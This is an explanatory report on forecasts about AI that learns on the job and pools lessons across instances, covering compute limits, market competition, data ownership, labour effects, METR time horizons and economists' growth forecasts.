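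These low figures depend heavily on how fast the weak links disappear, which economists usually estimate from past automation. That record could be a poor guide if automated researchers soon invent a much better way to learn, an idea that Patel found implausible in December 2025 but had accepted by November 2026. Even then, AI would need robots, factories and permission to use them before it could remove the physical weak links. Patel cites Damon Binder's research on how long a fully automated economy would take to duplicate everything in it, and thinks such an economy could double every year, though not within the next five years.

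### How many instances today's chips could run

Patel's scenario has billions of AI workers, far more than the world's chips could run today. Dylan Patel expects the world to have about 200 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of 2028, after adding roughly 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. That implies about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

The number of instances this could support depends on how much computing each one needs. Epoch AI writes that an instance of a leading model runs on a few dozen chips. If a modern chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, a gigawatt can power 500,000 chips, or about 14,000 instances at 36 chips each. But developers normally use the same chips to serve many customers at once. Patel's figure of a million workers per gigawatt allows half a chip per worker, so each set of 36 chips would have to serve 72 workers.

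The number of instances that can run also depends on how much each has to remember. An AI accountant with a complete record of three years' work needs about 3 terabytes of fast memory, even with one of the more memory-efficient designs. About four such accountants could share a rack of 72 chips, with some room left for the model itself, and a gigawatt can power about 7,000 racks.

| What each instance needs | Instances per gigawatt | Instances on 80 gigawatts |
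|---|---|---|
| 36 chips of its own | 14,000 | 1.1 million |
| 3 terabytes for a record of its work | 28,000 | 2.2 million |
| Half a chip (Patel's figure) | 1 million | 80 million |

The gap between the last two rows gives developers a practical reason to put pooled lessons into the weights. Many AI accountants can share the same weights, so a developer could run many more of them on the same chips.

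Even 80 million AI workers is too high an estimate for now, because developers use many of their chips for research and training. Dylan Patel says leading AI companies use about 40% of their computing to serve customers. At that share, the world's chips could run 32 million AI workers. That would add about 1% to today's workforce, though an AI worker that never slept could do the work of several people.

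Patel credits OpenAI with about 10 million AI labourers this year, which is hard to reconcile with his figure of a million workers per gigawatt. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI will end the year with more than 5 gigawatts. That would support perhaps 5 or 6 million workers, even if the company stopped all its research.

At today's efficiency, a billion AI workers would need 1,000 gigawatts, about twice as much electricity as the United States uses on average. Nobody plans to build that much computing soon. But Patel says that the computing a model needs to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the computing needed to run a worker fell as quickly, each gigawatt could support nine times as many workers by the end of 2028, and 200 gigawatts could run 1.8 billion. A 40% share of that capacity could run about 720 million. These estimates don't count any improvement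 in the chips.

A few more years of the same trends would bring the total to several billion, but two things could slow this down. AI that can do a whole job may need more computing than Dylan Patel assumes, especially if it has to think at length about each decision. Patel also expects AI companies to use a growing share of their chips for research, because they think a better model will eventually earn them more than serving another customer would.

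AI systems could benefit from pooling what they learn with far fewer than billions of instances. A million AI accountants would gain as much experience in a year as 110,000 bookkeepers do over their careers. If lessons start to repeat long before there are billions of instances, a shortage of chips would limit how much work AI can do far more than how much it can learn.

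## Who would capture the gains

Competition between equally good AIs would leave most of the gains with customers, so a provider can keep a large share only if its customers would lose something by switching. If the best rival's AI accountant is worth $10,000 a year less to a firm than the provider's pooled one, the provider can charge about $10,000 a year more than the rival does.

### Learning from all customers and learning about one

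Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways to get such a lead. With across-user learning, each customer's data improves the product for everyone, as when Google Maps predicts traffic better because more drivers use it. With within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product for that customer, as when a Nest thermostat learns a household's habits. An AI accountant could learn in both ways. Learning the rule about deducted credits would help every firm, while learning one firm's approval rules would help only that firm and make it harder for that firm to leave.

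In one model, two providers compete on price for identical customers each year. Either may sell at a loss for a while to learn from customers. The incumbent keeps the market unless the newcomer's product, excluding what either has learned, is better by at least a threshold $\Delta$.

A simple case shows what determines the threshold. Suppose the incumbent's learning is worth $L$ a year to each customer, and a newcomer would have to serve the market for $k$ years before it learned the same things. Then

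$$\Delta = (1-\delta^k)\,L,$$

where $\delta$ is today's value of a dollar received next year. If $L$ is $1,000 and $\delta$ is 0.9, a newcomer that needs one year to catch up wins if its product is better by $100 a year. If it needs five years, its product has to be better by $410. A large stock of data therefore protects the incumbent only if rivals are slow to match it. A rival that learns faster, or can go on learning for longer, may overtake the incumbent despite starting with less.

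Both kinds of learning have the same threshold but produce different profits. Suppose the two products are otherwise equally good and catching up takes a year. If the incumbent's lead comes from knowing one firm well, that firm loses $1,000 by switching. After a year with the newcomer, both providers know the firm equally well, and competition removes the premium. A firm that anticipates this won't pay the incumbent more than $1,000 above cost in total, however long it stays. If the lead comes from all customers' experience, the newcomer learns almost nothing from one firm switching. The incumbent can then charge the extra $1,000 every year, which is worth $10,000 today.

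Pooling is thus worth more to a provider than lock-in, as long as customers think ahead. If they consider only this year's costs, both kinds of learning are equally profitable.

Customers of a product that learns in both ways also have to guess what other customers will do. A firm that spends months teaching an AI accountant will want the provider with the largest pool. Hagiu and Wright show that a worse product can win simply because everyone expects everyone else to choose it. But in *Data-enabled learning* they also judge that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, like those of a marketplace. Hagiu (2024) gave one reason in a talk at Toulouse, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*: a rival can buy data or start from an open model more easily than it can persuade a marketplace's users to move.

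### Patel's change of mind about rivals

In December 2025, Patel expected progress on continual learning to come in steps, so he didn't think the first company to make some would dominate the market. One company would release a partial version, and the others would learn how it worked by using it and soon have something slightly better. The top three companies had kept overtaking each other every month or so, even though people had expected earlier feedback loops, such as data from chat users, to protect the leaders. Patel wasn't sure why, but suggested poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering as possible reasons.

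By August 2026 he had come to expect the leaders to pull ahead. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that the best model would attract the hardest work and the most useful feedback, which would make it better still. He also expected customers to become locked in. At the time, a programmer could start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without losing anything. But once a model had spent months learning about a firm, its provider could demand much higher margins.

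Patel thinks companies would release models sooner if the models learned mainly at work. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. Under these conditions, such a delay would give a competitor four months of experience that Anthropic didn't have, and the competitor could release a worse model and still end up ahead. Earlier releases would leave companies less time for safety tests.

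He also predicts that providers will subsidise customers who let them train on difficult and valuable work, much as Google gives away search. Customers who refuse might not get the best models at all. The subsidies fit Hagiu and Wright's model, in which providers sell below cost when the learning is worth enough.

The December and August views conflict less than they seem to. A rival that copies a learning method still lacks what the leader's instances have learned with it, though it can copy some of that too. It could pay for the pooled AI accountant and train its own model on the answers. That model would learn the rule about deducted credits, because any customer can get the accountant to apply it, but not one firm's approval rules, which the accountant should reveal only to that firm. So the more profitable kind of learning in Hagiu and Wright's model is also easier to copy.

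Policy researchers disagree about whether data keeps rivals out. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (March 2025) argues that it doesn't, because developers can buy training data or get it free. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) in effect replies that power comes from controlling the data people will produce in future. Radsch's argument fits continual learning better, because a rival can buy old invoices but not the corrections that bookkeepers will make next month to someone else's AI accountant.

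### How close the open models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days after proprietary models these models reach the same scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gave a similar figure for Chinese models in September.

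The gap is also small in practice. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue past $65 billion.

This supports Patel's December view. OpenAI and Anthropic have had huge numbers of users for years, and the feedback hasn't given them a lead that rivals can't close. It is much less relevant to his August view, because no leading model yet learns from each customer in the way he means. The comparison also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. If AI progress speeds up, 93 days will amount to a larger difference in ability.

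Competing models may be close in capability partly because some are trained on rivals' outputs, a practice called distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that distillation from American models plausibly contributes a good deal to what Chinese models can do. They also list smuggled chips, purchased practice tasks and espionage, so distillation's share is unclear. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. Leading providers may therefore be able to protect part of their lead, although they can't hide a model's answers from rivals and still sell them to everyone else.

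Open models matter even to firms that never use them, because they limit what the leading provider can charge. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the winner charges for its whole lead, so customers end up no better off than they would have been with the losing provider. If the alternative is a cheap open model three months behind, the leader can charge extra only for what those three months are worth.

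Dylan Patel believes that most of the value of AI models goes to their users. The trading firm Jane Street, he says, makes far more from the models than Anthropic makes from Jane Street, though he gives no figures. But he also told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt of computing, three to five times what the computing costs. The owners of chips could take a growing share. Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get most of the world's computing in 2028.

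### What separate weights would cost

Patel's August essay gives another reason large customers might gain more than small ones. If every firm needs its own full set of weights, only a large firm can run them cheaply.

To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Having read them once, they can use them to write the next token for many users at the same time. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained to Patel how to calculate the number of simultaneous users a provider needs. Let $P$ be the model's total weights and $A$ the number it actually uses for each token. The chips can read $M$ weights a second and calculate with $C$. One token for each of $B$ users then takes at least $P/M$ seconds of reading and $BA/C$ seconds of calculation. The two are equal when

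$$B = \frac{C}{M} \times \frac{P}{A}.$$

On most chips $C/M$ is about 300. Pope takes $P/A$ to be 8 for DeepSeek V3, which gives Patel's figure of 2,400. But Pope also says the model uses 37 billion of its 700 billion weights for each token. That makes $P/A$ about 19 and the efficient number about 5,700.

With fewer users, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. A lone user's chips read only the $A$ weights in use, but each read produces just one token, so a token costs up to $C/M$, or 300, times as much as in a full batch. Reading the stored context adds to the cost in both cases, which lowers this ratio. Patel's estimate of a penalty of 100 times or more is therefore reasonable.

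If each of the thousand firms had its own weights and one AI accountant, every firm would pay roughly this penalty. If the firms instead shared one set of weights and all the accountants were writing at once, each token would cost only about 2.4 to 5.7 times the minimum, and the provider could use the remaining capacity to serve other customers.

A firm would have to be very large to fill a batch alone. Pope estimates that 2,000 users at a time produce about 128,000 tokens a second, which is the output of 11,000 AI workers if each writes a million tokens a day. That volume is small for an AI provider. Pope puts it at about a thousandth of the traffic of Google's Gemini, so this cost alone would leave room for many competing providers.

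#### When small add-on weights are enough

Most of the penalty disappears if a firm's lessons fit into an adapter, the small set of extra weights that companies such as Engram train for each customer. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the calculation. For an input $x$, each layer of the model computes

$$y = xW + xUV,$$

where $W$ is the large matrix that all customers share, and $U$ and $V$ are the firm's own small ones. The chips can calculate $xW$ for everyone together and then add each firm's correction.

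*Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) served up to 1,024 very small adapters on a single graphics card in this way. Fully retrained weights can't share the calculation, because each firm would need its own version of $W$. Adapters still slow the system down. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handled up to three times as many requests by switching off each adapter partway through an answer, which reduced accuracy by an average of 2.9% in relative terms. That suggests adapters caused a slowdown of a few times at most in those tests, compared with a hundred times or more for separate weights.

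Adapters can also hold quite a lot of information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that they learned as well as full retraining on small and medium datasets, and that in reinforcement learning even the smallest adapters did. One experiment used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt gives one bit of feedback, right or wrong, that is 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter had 3 million weights. An AI accountant that was told whether it had handled each of 10,000 invoices a year correctly would collect only 10,000 bits a year.

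Written explanations contain more information than verdicts, and adapters learned less efficiently once the data exceeded their capacity. Patel's argument therefore applies mainly to firms with a lot of specialised knowledge, such as a drug company with decades of laboratory records. Many of these firms are large enough to fill a batch anyway. A small firm with a lot of unusual data would be worst off.

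### Who controls the records of work

Providers can pool only what firms agree to share. Reed argues that if AI does need data from real work, the organisations that have it are much more powerful than they realise. He thinks this matters most for Europe, which has little chance of building the best models but has long experience in science and industry.

 

Large firms have good reasons to keep their records from a provider that also serves their competitors. Pathways AI adds that a firm can avoid lock-in by storing its lessons as text that both Claude and ChatGPT can read.

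Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, explain why such caution can be bad for everyone else. Data is non-rival, so society gains when many firms use it, but firms may hoard their data for fear that competitors will use it to displace them. In the paper's model, the outcome is close to the best possible if consumers own the data about themselves, because they weigh their privacy against the money and sell to many firms.

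This solution fits data from work less well. A driver loses no business when her data improves another company's cars, but a wholesaler that sells its purchasing records may help a competing wholesaler. Suppose a lesson would save each of 999 other firms $10, and sharing it would cost the firm that learned it $2,000 in lost advantage. The others would gain $9,990, so a provider that could collect a third of that could pay the firm enough to share. But if rival providers can quickly copy the lesson by distillation, it will spread easily, but competition will stop the provider from charging for it, which reduces what anyone will pay for new lessons.

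Governments could make the leading provider share its data with rivals. Hagiu and Wright find that this can leave customers worse off, because a newcomer that expects to receive the data has less reason to charge low prices to win customers. Sharing helps customers most reliably when the newcomer is far behind.

Business contracts have so far favoured learning about one customer over pooling what is learned from many. In 2025, OpenAI said it didn't train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's commercial terms ruled such training out. In August 2025, however, Anthropic began asking individual users to let it train on their conversations. Patel predicts that providers will demand training rights from businesses, which would reverse these business terms.

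Pathways AI says most enterprises didn't use Claude Fable after its release because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days, though it offers no figures. Firms that won't even let a provider store their data for a month would be unlikely to let it train on that data. A provider could still threaten to withhold its best model, but the threat is weaker while an open model is only three months behind. A large bank could probably negotiate an exception, but a small wholesaler would have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere.

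### Workers whose experience can be copied

When the bookkeeper explains the deducted credit to the AI accountant, her employer pays her for a few minutes' work, but the lesson may save time at a thousand firms. Her experience used to give her bargaining power because she could take it to another employer. Once the AI accountant has learned what she knows, her employer keeps that knowledge when she leaves.

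A bookkeeper probably couldn't sell her experience for much, because most bookkeepers know similar things. If a million bookkeepers earn $60,000 each, their wages total $60 billion a year. Forethought suggested recording 1,000 people in an occupation for four months. A developer could pay 1,000 bookkeepers $1 million each to be recorded and spend less than 2% of the occupation's annual wages, while the other 999,000 got nothing. It wouldn't have to pay that much, since any of the million could take part. Someone with rare knowledge could ask for more, and so could a union that represented the whole occupation.

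The fees that an AI monopolist can charge also depend on displaced workers' other options, according to the model in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025). If the bookkeeper would accept $30,000 rather than lose her job, for example, her employer has little reason to pay more than that for an AI that does the same work. The monopolist in the model charges for both access and use, and if a government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. Regulating both fees, and helping displaced workers into new jobs, can raise national welfare.

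AI could help new workers by teaching them what experienced colleagues know, as the customer-support assistant did, but employers may also hire fewer of them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records up to mid-2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers held steady or grew. Pay changed little. In the same year, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found a similar pattern in résumés and job postings. Firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer.

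These studies can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes, such as the hiring slump in technology after 2022. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark by 2024. All this evidence predates the models of 2026.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from books more easily than what they learn at work, which would explain why older workers have done better. AI that learned on the job would weaken that protection. A bookkeeper might then lose the extra pay she earns for her experience, even if her firm still needed someone to approve payments.

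Firms might also stop producing experienced workers. Bookkeepers learn to recognise unusual invoices by handling thousands of ordinary ones, which are the first a firm would give to an AI. Someone still has to explain the next unusual invoice, but a firm has little reason to spend years training that person if it expects its AI to learn the explanation from another firm through the pool.

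## Forecasts of timing and scale

Forecasts by well-informed people of AI's progress and economic effects range from 2026 to the 2040s. Some of these forecasters disagree, but many are predicting different events. An AI could match the best AI researchers years before one can learn bookkeeping on the job, which is the event a firm would want to forecast when deciding whether to train another bookkeeper. Economic growth might respond later still.

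### How Patel's dates have moved

Patel has published forecasts in four essays since June 2025.

| Date of essay | Event | When Patel expected it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | Even odds by 2028 |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
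| December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| December 2025 | Billions of human-like AIs can copy and merge what they learn | In the next decade or two |
| June 2026 | A shared model absorbs lessons from week-long work sessions | End of 2027, with no probability |
| November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
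| November 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

The 2032 date and the "5 to 10 years" forecast concern nearly the same event and are consistent, since five to ten years from December 2025 runs from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. Patel's concrete standard, in the June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, was that after six months an AI video editor should understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would.

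The sketch for the end of 2027, also for the Dwarkesh Podcast, doesn't require the shared model to learn as well as a person. It doesn't contradict Patel's 2032 date, because he had already written in December that companies would release early versions years before anyone reached human level. In the sketch, every user's sessions improve the model for everyone, so Patel expects pooling to begin while AIs still learn worse than people do.

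The November forecast is about how good AI will be at each field, however it gets there. Experts in most fields keep learning at work, so an AI that matched them at everything would probably have to learn about as well as they do. If so, Patel has in effect moved his forecast for human-level learning from 2032 to 2030 or earlier. His forecast for superintelligence changed the most. Earlier in 2026, he would have put it at least most of a decade away, but AI's progress in mathematics and AI research changed his mind.

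In December 2025, Patel expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. Revenue is growing faster than he expected. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had passed a rate of $100 billion a year by August 2026, though their models still couldn't learn a job as a person does. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how close continual learning is.

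### Other dates for learning on the job

In reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a human by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's date. The two had similar dates for AI that could do taxes. Their dates for learning on the job differed because Kokotajlo expected automated AI research to solve the remaining problems quickly. Greenblatt's median for "things going crazy" was about 2032, and he expected AI research to be fully automated before models learned as efficiently as the best people. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both taxes and learning on the job.

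Researchers disagreed just as much in late 2025. In October, Karpathy said that fixing the weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. In December, Sholto Douglas said that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Late in 2026, whether he was right depends on how continual learning is defined. Leading models now keep useful notes from one session to the next, but none updates its weights from each customer's work.

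A public forecasting question, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, avoids some of this ambiguity. LMArena ranks models by users' votes. Small adapters that the developer updates between sessions count as weight-based online learning, but saved notes, document search and long context windows don't. The answer could therefore be yes because a chatbot keeps a separate adapter for each user, even if nothing it learns from one user reaches another. Anyone interested in the thousand AI accountants would also need to ask whether an instance at one firm improves because of work at another.

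### The chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029

In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed with Patel how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%.

In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, AI systems will keep improving AI software for many orders of magnitude before progress stalls, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. In that scenario, the world might get ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

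Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is compatible with a 20% chance of such powerful AI before 2029, if an explosion would bring full automation soon afterwards. For the total to reach 50% by the end of 2040, the twelve years from 2029 need to add only 30 percentage points. That is a chance of about 4% in each year that begins without it, compared with about 11% a year in 2027 and 2028. In June 2025, Patel similarly expected the yearly chance of a breakthrough to drop sharply after 2030, because he thought developers couldn't keep increasing the computing power used in training more than fourfold a year, as they had been doing.

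Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, separates two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually everything, including skills the first doesn't need, such as accounting, and could automate all white-collar work. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the group's forecasters think the first will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their individual probabilities that the second will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

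In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%, and nobody else in the group had given higher odds. The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, which the group took to mean that AI was making progress happen 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The study was therefore a good reason to expect faster progress, but also a reason to trust the model less. The group couldn't work out what had gone wrong with the model, and their various ways of extending the new trend gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

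Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also warns that people use "timelines" for very different events, including when an ability arrives, when it first affects the physical world, and when humans can no longer change course. A bookkeeper's employer would care mostly about when the effects on the physical world begin.

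### What METR's time horizons measure

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour.

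If the doubling continued, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours by mid-2028. That is about six months of full-time work, which is how long Patel would give his video editor to learn the job. But a model with a horizon of 1,000 hours might still fail Patel's test. The people METR times know the subject but are new to the project, so the comparison leaves out what an experienced employee knows about a firm. The measure also doesn't show whether a model does better on its second project because of its first, or whether other instances benefit. An AI accountant could reconcile a year of invoices in one long task and retain nothing about the firm's suppliers for the following year.

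Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that agents' results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

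METR's time horizons are uncertain, though the trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of doubling, that would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

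Equal steps on the chart may also require unequal amounts of progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as the time a person needs increases. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

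The discrepancy is much larger when the comparison is with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's data gave an estimate of 26.7 hours for 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes. For the same models, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

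A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate, real work would lag the tests by a year and a half. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Some of the gap may not reflect ability, since staff sometimes give an AI a task that nobody could complete. But an employer's experience will be closer to Naam's figures than to METR's, and forecasts that treat a time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over probably give dates that are too early.

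### What economists expect for growth

Economists in the most relevant survey predict much less change than Patel does. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year. Standard forecasts without a special allowance for AI were about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

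The researchers also asked how fast the economy would grow if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, while the AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. For comparison, the American economy grew by about 4% a year during the post-war boom.

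Some readers found it odd that economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and yet expected ordinary growth. Their answers are in fact consistent. They gave the rapid scenario 14%, which leaves 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. Their growth forecasts for 2050 were 3.5%, 2.8% and 2.0% respectively, so a rough average is

$$0.14 \times 3.5 + 0.47 \times 2.8 + 0.39 \times 2.0 \approx 2.6\%.$$

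The economists therefore differ from Patel mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy, because they expect it to spread slowly. At the AI experts' rate of 5.3% a year, an economy would take about 13 years to double, while Patel thinks a fully automated one could double every year.

The survey is limited as evidence about pooling because it closed months before METR's study of Anthropic and because its rapid scenario describes what AI can do but doesn't specify that copies share what they learn. An economist who expected 3.5% growth in that scenario might forecast more if AI learned every job at once, or might think that trucks and permits would limit growth just as much.

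### Why estimates of scale differ so much

Any estimate of how much output pooled AI could add has to combine several uncertain quantities. A simple version multiplies four factors:

$$G = L \times P \times N \times B.$$

Here $L$ is how well each instance learns, $P$ is how much pooling adds, $N$ is the number of instances, and $B$ is how far economic bottlenecks let their work become extra output. Suppose the true value of each factor could be three times higher or lower than the best guess. If the errors are independent, some of them will partly cancel. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale, and independent errors add as squares, so the uncertainty in $G$ is

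$$\sqrt{4}\,\ln 3 = \ln 9,$$

or ninefold either way. If all four errors move together, nothing cancels, and the uncertainty is $4 \ln 3 = \ln 81$, or 81-fold. With a best guess of 10% more output, the first case gives a range from about 1% to 90%. The second gives a range from about 0.1% to 810%.

The uncertainty is probably somewhere in between, because some of the factors are related. Automated research that produced a better learning algorithm might also make each instance cheaper to run, so $L$ and $N$ would rise together. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty would be about 32-fold. But an AI that learns very well has less need of other instances' lessons, so a high $L$ may come with a low $P$, which would narrow the range.

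Multiplication also fails when something else limits output. In the two-input example, AI does half of all work by cost. If the amount of AI work is estimated to rise a thousandfold, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of nine, the true increase is between 111-fold and 9,000-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output rises 1.98-fold at the low end and 2.00-fold at the high end. With an elasticity of 1, it rises 11-fold or 95-fold. An economist who believes the elasticity is 0.5 can therefore be confident about growth while knowing almost nothing about how well AI will learn, whereas at an elasticity of 1, errors in every factor matter.

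More research on merging weights might therefore do little to settle how much the economy would grow. If bottlenecks are tight, doubling the benefit of pooling hardly changes output. The best way to narrow the estimate would then be to study how easily firms can reorganise around cheap AI work.

### How much Patel's revision should count

Patel talks to many leading researchers and has publicly explained why he changed his mind, so his revision deserves attention. But he is a commentator who wrote in June 2025 that he was not an AI researcher. Readers can judge his arguments directly, and most of his evidence was public.

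The recent revisions also aren't independent. Patel and Kokotajlo's group both relied on the same METR study, much of whose evidence Anthropic redacted, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached their conclusions separately. Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who changed their forecast dates in November were correcting for having missed what AI companies had been reporting for months. Readers who had already taken those reports into account have less reason to change their own forecasts.

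Suppose a reader gives an explosion before 2029 a 20% chance, and thinks Patel would be twice as likely to change his mind if one were coming as if one were not. The reader's odds then rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. If the reader has already allowed for METR's study and the results in mathematics, Patel's revision might be only 1.1 times as likely if an explosion were coming, and the probability rises to just 22%.

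Past forecasts give some reason to expect that current ones are too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on world politics underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. However, most of these predictions were about AI's abilities, and people who forecast abilities well may not forecast economic growth well.

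Even specialists often revise their dates, both earlier and later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the group calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

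A revision can also go too far. In January, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, when a model had already reached about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's best figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original guess. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat each new date, including Patel's 2030, as final.

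### Signs that would narrow the range

Several measurements over the next two years would help to separate these forecasts:

- An AI accountant's error rate in its first and sixth months at the same firm, with no new model released in between, would show whether it learns on the job. Existing tests don't always cover this. The first version of Continual Learning Bench compared saved conversations, retrieved memories and notes, according to AI Engineer, and left out methods that update the weights.
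- If a new instance's error rate on its first day at a new firm fell as the pool grew, and the developer changed nothing else, pooling would be the likely cause.
- Patel's tax test needs only a small business and a week of a manager's work, including chasing missing receipts and filing the return. If AI still can't do it reliably by the end of 2028, his forecast of expert-level AI by 2030 will look doubtful.
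- By the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's group expects AI companies to prefer AI researchers to the best human ones. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions could come true in Kokotajlo's world as well, so the research milestone is the more useful one to watch.
- The earlier releases that Patel predicted in his August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast would be weak evidence, because competition alone could cause them. Large discounts for firms that let a provider train on their work would be clearer evidence, because they would show what the provider thinks the experience is worth.

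Economic statistics will probably be the last to change. American growth above 3.5% for several years would exceed what the median economist expected even from rapid AI progress, but a single good year could result from a boom in building data centres or a recovery from a recession. Output per worker in accounting would be a more direct measure if it counted finished accounts and their accuracy rather than invoices processed.
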